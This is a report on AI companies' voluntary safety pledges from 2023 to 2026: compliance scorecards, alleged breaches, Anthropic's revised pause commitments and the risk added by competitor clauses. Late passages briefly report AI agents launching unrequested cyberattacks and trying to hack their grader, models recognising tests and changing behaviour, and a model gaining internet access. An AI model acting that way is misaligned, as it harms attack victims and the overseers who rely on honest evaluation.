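| Bruges and German merchants | Bruges, relative to each merchant | Yes, as a group | The merchants, once they could act together | Breaches, then better terms that held |
| Naval treaties | Japan for a time, though the United States had more industry | Yes, to limit American building | The United States, by outbuilding Japan | Exit with two years' notice |
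| Institutions built after 1945 | The United States at the outset and again after 1991 | Yes, but less urgently after 1991 | Other members, weakly | Many survived, while the United States rewrote, weakened or left others |
| New START | Neither party, though China grew outside it | Yes, for limits and information | Either party | Inspections stopped, then the treaty lapsed |

The contrast between Bruges and the Native treaties is the most useful one for judging when weakness is dangerous. In both cases, one party faced many weaker ones and tried to deal with them separately. But Bruges wanted merchants to keep coming, and robbing them would have ended the trade, whereas the United States wanted land, which stayed valuable after its owners had gone. A stronger party has much less reason to keep its word if it can take what it wants once and keep it. Unity might have won Native nations more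 time or better prices, but the United States would still have valued their continued presence less than Bruges valued that of the merchants.

The naval treaties and the American withdrawals also suggest that a state can leave an agreement that still serves it, because the people who control its government change or disagree about its interests. Models that treat each party as a single decision-maker leave out this possibility. In the 1790s, settlers and the federal government likewise wanted different things, and federal treaties with Native nations became less secure as the settlers gained political influence.

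Five well-known cases cannot establish how often any of this happens. Historians write more about agreements that collapse than about those that quietly continue, and a writer who expects strong parties to break their word can easily find examples. Other cases would suggest the opposite. In 1817 the United States and Britain agreed to keep only a few small armed ships on the Great Lakes. The United States has since become far stronger than Canada. It gave notice to end the agreement in 1864 but withdrew the notice within months, and the agreement is still in force. In 1977 the United States agreed to give up the Panama Canal, although a 1903 treaty had granted it control of the canal zone forever and Panama could not have taken the canal by force.

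Hindsight can also make the reasoning circular, if we infer that a state no longer needed its partner because it left, then explain its leaving by that lack of need. The guild case largely avoids this problem because the value of foreign trade to Bruges was plain before each boycott. People still disagree about what the United States has lost through its withdrawals, so the table's answer for those cases is partly a judgement. The five cases are a limited guide to AI because they all involve rulers, states or merchants who could observe much of what the other side was doing. None involves a regulator overseeing a party that had become too expert for it to check, or a party that could copy itself.

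## How far AI companies have kept their joint safety pledges

AI companies have made joint safety pledges since 2023, and outsiders have checked how well they kept the earlier ones. The pledges are mainly promises to governments, and in the first two, no company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. If one company breaks its pledge, the others are still expected to keep theirs and have no agreed way to respond. A company's main reasons to keep such a pledge are therefore its reputation, the chance that governments will pass laws if it doesn't, and its own belief that the precautions are worthwhile.

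### The four pledges

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, then 8 more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 | Test models, share information about risks, protect models from theft, report publicly | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model whose risks the company cannot control | February 2025 for the framework |
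| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | None reported |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | None |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms of the 2023 pledge. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first version in July. Its eight commitments included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangerous abilities), guarding model weights (the files needed to run a model) and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could have argued that it covered nothing it was selling at the time. The September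 version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Companies said they would follow the commitments until laws on the same issues took effect, but the White House created no way to monitor them and no penalty for breaking them.

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit were easier to check. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a strong commitment, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether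 it has crossed them. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why, and the text contains no penalties for breaking the commitments.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the third pledge on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both describe the same signatories and four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced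 no way to enforce it.

The terms that Mascellino lists omit the risk thresholds and the promise to stop that were in the Seoul commitments. They add outside auditors, which the 2023 pledge lacked, but the auditors report to the company's board, not the public. The signatories also disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

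The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and the signatories did not agree on any common limits on risk.

The two pledges from late 2026 are too recent for anyone to have measured compliance. Outsiders may never be able to measure compliance with a separate voluntary framework that the US government and leading developers agreed to in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy around it.

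### What companies can show for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for public evidence from the company itself that it had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

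Compliance varied even more between promises than between companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
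| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest score. Eleven companies received no credit for it, and the other five received at most two of three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible, because the average could not exceed 21% with these scores. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest score, at 34%. Labelling AI-generated audio and images scored 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate audio or images and so met the commitment by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

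These figures measure what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the pledge did not require them to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some scores are generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

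### Who met the Seoul deadline

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that 12 companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, so the other eight of the 20 signatories had not kept their promise to publish one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total and notes that the eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Comparing the 20 signatories with the 12 companies shows that the other five were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some of the eight could argue that the commitments cover only models as capable as the most advanced ones, which they do not build, but all eight had agreed to publish a policy.

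Publishing a policy was not enough to meet the commitments. Three of the elements METR looked for in each policy are close to what companies promised in Seoul: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six companies' policies contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is slightly too strict, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by measures other than capability. Still, it suggests that between six and 12 of the 20 signatories had put the central promise in writing.

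It is hard to hold a company even to its written policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the 12 policies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. They found the wording so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. They add that low scores may be natural in a field that has had only a few years to develop what those industries built up over decades.

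### The AI Safety Index

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and those in the two areas closest to the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
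| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Eight of these companies also received grades in the previous edition, in December 2025. Between the two editions, Meta's grade rose and the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may account for some of the change.

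The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose policies had contained all three elements of the Seoul promise. The reviewers wrote that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

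Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral judge. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and four of the nine did not. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own safety controls. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven disagreed. The grades are therefore best treated as the judgement of well-informed critics. The finding that pause promises were weakened is firmer,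 because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

### Reported breaches

Scorecards rarely show that a company has broken a particular rule. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for such cases by comparing companies' published policies with what they release. Gallagher describes the group's main findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The findings concern companies' own frameworks, which the companies had also promised in Seoul to follow.

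In the clearest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

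Whether OpenAI broke its safety policy depends on how one reads the policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

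Google's policy requires new safety tests when an update materially increases a model's performance. Google released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new tests, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and found Deep Think safe. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, but has not shown this.

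Gallagher's account of the companies' replies comes from the group accusing them, and no independent body has ruled on any of the three cases. These cases also cannot be used to estimate how often companies break their rules, because the Midas Project looks for violations at a few well-known developers.

### Why compliance was weak

The burden of keeping each pledge explains part of the pattern. Every company reported what its models can do, which is good advertising, but only Anthropic reported a programme against insider threats, which costs money and restricts its staff. The promise to pause is probably the most burdensome, and four leading developers have retreated from it. But burden doesn't explain why no company received credit for helping the public understand AI, which firms of this size could easily afford. It is also hard to tell from the security results whether a company has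 avoided the burden or is keeping its defences secret, since a company with excellent defences and a company with none may both disclose nothing.

Vague wording makes pledges difficult both to keep and to check. Wang and colleagues blame it for many of their own scoring disagreements, and OpenAI relied on it in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI's limit was a single number, but the company still released a model that exceeded it. The precise wording did help outsiders notice the problem.

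None of the pledges that researchers have measured carried a penalty for breaking them, so the lack of penalties cannot explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. It may well have lowered every company's score, but testing this would require a comparison with similar promises that carry real penalties, and the scorecards include no such promises.

The change of government in the United States is easier to rule out as a cause of the earlier results. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before President Trump took office. Six of the eight Seoul signatories with no published policy a year later are based outside the United States. American politics could still have contributed to the retreat of 2025 and 2026. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, according to Duball, and companies have less reason to keep a voluntary pledge if they no longer need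 it to hold off a law.

Some company insiders blame rivalry. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said it had put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Rivalry seems unlikely to be the main cause of weak compliance in general, because the companies competing hardest to build the most capable models, which it should affect most, have the best records in Wang and colleagues' scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Rivalry more convincingly explains why leading developers abandoned their most demanding promise while keeping many less demanding ones. Even there, much of the evidence is companies'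 own testimony, and a company has reason to prefer an explanation that blames its competitors.

The explanation most closely related to capability gaps is that developers increasingly know more than their overseers can check, but it also has the least direct evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, ranked by how far the AI system's abilities exceed those of its human overseers. The gap is smallest for sentencing tools in American courts, which any trained statistician could check if the makers disclosed how they work. It is largest for the voluntary commitments of leading developers, whose newest models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so disclosure alone is not enough. Oversight tended to be weaker where the gap was larger. But voluntary commitments are also the weakest kind of rule in the comparison, and Rost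 says that six cases cannot show whether the gap or the type of rule is responsible. He also made all the ratings himself, and he studied the gap between overseers and AI systems, which may not match the gap between overseers and developers.

The reported breaches suggest that outsiders have so far lacked information and authority more than expertise. Recognizing that 71.9% is more than 50% took no special skill. In Google's case, outsiders could not tell which model they were using, and Google could have told them. Access has been a problem from the beginning. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI's case is different because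 OpenAI itself had no robust test for the disputed ability. More disputes may be like this as models improve, and an overseer could not settle them just by demanding documents.

The data therefore show that the new administration did not cause the low scores of 2024, and that the strongest competitors were not the worst at documenting compliance. They cannot separate the effect of a widening gap between developers and overseers from the effect of having no penalties, because every pledge lacked penalties while the gap was presumably widening. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow the same promise for several years under overseers with different powers and levels of access.

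### What the pledges achieved

Voluntary pledges seem to have helped spread some safety practices. METR's first review of safety policies, in August 2024, covered three companies. Sixteen months later the number had risen to 12, including some in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and all 12 described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Some of these companies might have published a policy anyway, since the selection argument about treaties also applies to companies, which tend to sign what they already intend to do. But the Seoul commitments gave them a deadline. Wang and colleagues also note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches before anyone knows which works best.

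The pledges also let critics check companies against their own commitments. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of a breach only because xAI had published a limit. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies had shown little interest in its survey at first, whereas five of the nine answered the latest one. This is modest evidence that public comparison affects companies that care about their reputations, though xAI, which received one of the lowest grades, did not reply.

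Supporters of light regulation think governments should build on this. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the 2026 accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. California, New York and the European Union have since based legal duties on the voluntary frameworks, and those duties would have been harder to write without them. Gallagher objects that the laws still leave companies to write most of the rules, so a company can comply by promising less.

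## How pledges to pause AI development changed between 2023 and 2026

By mid-2026, four leading developers, including Anthropic, had weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic's promise is the easiest to trace because the company publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had published such a policy, and many rivals later modelled theirs on it.

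### Anthropic's promise, version by version

The 2023 policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, or a pause in development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The promise was vaguest about the most dangerous models, because Anthropic had defined the safeguards for the nearest levels of capability in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, as it explained when announcing the 2026 rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

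The policy also had an exception for rivals' conduct, which was narrow at first. The 2023 wording, quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the exception to a much more ordinary event, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

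The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards although it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. But eight days before activating those safeguards, it had loosened the requirements for them. According to Anthropic's list of revisions, its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly exempted the company only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

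Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, previously required for later models, became a recommendation.

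Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that this reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked equivalent ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because the weaker safeguards now stay in force in that case instead of the stronger ones.

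| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses | It may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic pauses | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause | It must delay if it clearly leads, or if all relevant rivals are demonstrably safer |
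| 3.4 (July 2026) | No general promise, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing | As in version 3.0 |

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as the latest. That version includes the line about strongly considering a pause, which is a much weaker promise than pausing. The revisions since February have been modest. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Another April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, require an outside review of the company's risk reports.

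### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was relaxing the promise in advance.

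Anthropic also described problems with the old policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

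Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judges that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had spoken of this pressure, led the rewrite. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt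 similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. Others argue that the original promise was stronger than the company now suggests. Anthropic changed the policy openly and had always kept the right to do so, so the change was not strictly a breach. But the people who relied on the promise had no say in the change. Anthropic needed only its board's approval, after consulting the trust, whereas Firm A needed Firm B's consent to shorten the battery tests.

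Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", and they still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, but a report that admits to high risk and defends going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

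Their view became more positive as they studied the policy more. They particularly value two additions: a public list of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months that covers some models Anthropic uses only internally. Losing the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because it had always been conditional and partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic had used its exception for rivals instead of pausing, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a weaker policy that is honest, and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

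This verdict depends partly on the guess that Anthropic would not have paused. The company delayed a model later in 2026, which is some evidence against that guess, though a delay of weeks is much easier than an open-ended pause. The new policy also relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting. By April 2026 the company had announced meeting two of its published safety goals, but it sets those goals and judges its own progress.

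### What Anthropic owes when it leads and when it trails

An appendix to the new policy explains how rivals' conduct affects Anthropic's duties. The appendix's requirements to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In the current version, a model counts as highly capable if models like it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table comes from the policy's rules on risk reports.

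| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed those rivals' precautions, and delay until it can |
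| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals | Publish the comparison and its reasoning |

If Anthropic is in the lead and cannot show that its model is safe, the policy requires it to delay only until its lead is no longer significant. Suppose Anthropic counts any lead over three months as significant. With a nine-month lead over its nearest rival, it would have to delay for up to six months, and could then go ahead even if it still could not show that the model was safe. With a four-month lead, it would have to delay for only one month. The policy does not define a significant lead.

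Anthropic may already have met one of the two conditions for this rule. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done. The rule also requires clear evidence that no rival would soon do the same, which is hard to find when rivals are only months behind.

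When Anthropic trails other developers, its duties depend on how careful they are. If all of those with highly capable models can contain the risk, Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead. If even one cannot, Anthropic no longer has that duty. It may then go ahead if it explains in a report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, its board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

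### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic and other companies measure their risks against their rivals' models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 did so, explicitly or implicitly.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable protections. It first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

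Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September, but could still lower its security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's definition of danger included a comparison with rivals' models. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without that model. If a rival's model could already cause the same catastrophe, a new Meta model might never reach the threshold. The safeguards tied to the threshold would then not apply, so Meta would not need to lower them.

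Such clauses restrain leaders more than followers. A leader whose new model is the first that can do something dangerous has no rival's model to point to, whereas a follower can often point to one that is already available. As the gap between them widens, more of what the follower builds will match something the leader has already released.

### How small increases in risk add up

These clauses rest on the assumption that a company adds little risk by weakening its safeguards when an equally capable and less protected model is already available. This is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If the only danger came from terrorists who always chose the least protected model, a second poorly protected model would make no difference. Williams and colleagues doubt that such people would always know which model was least protected, and add that two models together may enable more harm than either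 alone. The assumption is less plausible for accidents and loss of control, because each additional risky model is another chance for something to go wrong.

Suppose four companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The companies then take turns relaxing their safeguards. Each lets its model become half a percentage point riskier than its riskiest rival's, a difference it considers too small to matter.

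| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| After one round | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 8.7% |
| After two rounds | 3.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 5% | 16.0% |

No company goes more than half a percentage point above its riskiest rival, but the total risk quadruples because the level they compare themselves with keeps rising. If the companies measured the half point from the original 1%, all four would stop at 1.5%, and the total would be 5.9%.

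OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would prevent this gradual climb, but not a sudden drop in standards. Suppose three companies have models with a 1% risk each and a fourth releases one with a 5% risk, for a total risk of 7.8%. If the other three relax to 4.9%, each is still safer than the fourth, but the total rises to 18.3%. OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully would rule this out if the company estimated the risk correctly. But companies struggle to assess their own models and safeguards, and they know even less about their rivals'.

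Williams and colleagues compare the companies' reasoning to a legal problem about asbestos. If a worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two would have caused the same disease, each mine's owner could argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable.

### The delays and pauses of autumn 2026

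In the second half of 2026, developers paused some work even though they had weakened their written pledges. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

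That autumn, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a large group of AI agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

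Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the dates as November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. Unlike OpenAI's September pause, the delay was not a response to an incident, according to Amodei. Anthropic's appendix on competitors does not seem to have required it either.

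Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this wait experimental. Anthropic plans to publish proposals on the pace of AI research by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

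These steps may delay dangerous AI by much less time than they last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The model's median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can continue their other work during the delay.

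The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's group favours a much longer halt.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland could both be right, because Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Outsiders also can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway.

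### How wide the gaps are now

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Figures from the research group Epoch AI support this. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the model scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 169 for OpenAI's best model. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic led by roughly four months. By 17 November, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly drawn level.

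The gap between leaders and followers is wider. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His estimate broadly matches other accounts, but he favours strict limits on exports to China and has an interest in how people see the race.

The gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release is harder to measure. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Holding back releases can widen this gap if internal development continues. Customers are then safer from the newest models, but outside researchers cannot test the most capable systems unless the company gives them access. Rivals may also underestimate how far ahead the company is, which makes any promise that depends on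 who is leading harder to check.

### Close rivals, a wider gap or a nearer threshold?

Close rivals made a promise to pause burdensome, but Anthropic had strong rivals in 2023 as well, so they do not explain why it dropped the promise in 2026. One difference by then was that its models were much closer to its thresholds. According to Anthropic's list of revisions, the company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own.

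Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a more demanding one and removed the obligation. Anthropic still published a report on those risks for Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work. But the timing suggests that the company found it easier to make a conditional commitment when the condition was far from being met.

There is less evidence that the promise weakened because Anthropic had become more capable than its overseers. Its thresholds were hard to apply because even Anthropic could not measure its models well enough. The federal government also showed little interest in enforcing such promises, which is different from being unable to enforce them. As tests become less informative, however, outsiders will find it harder to dispute a company's claim that it has not reached a threshold.

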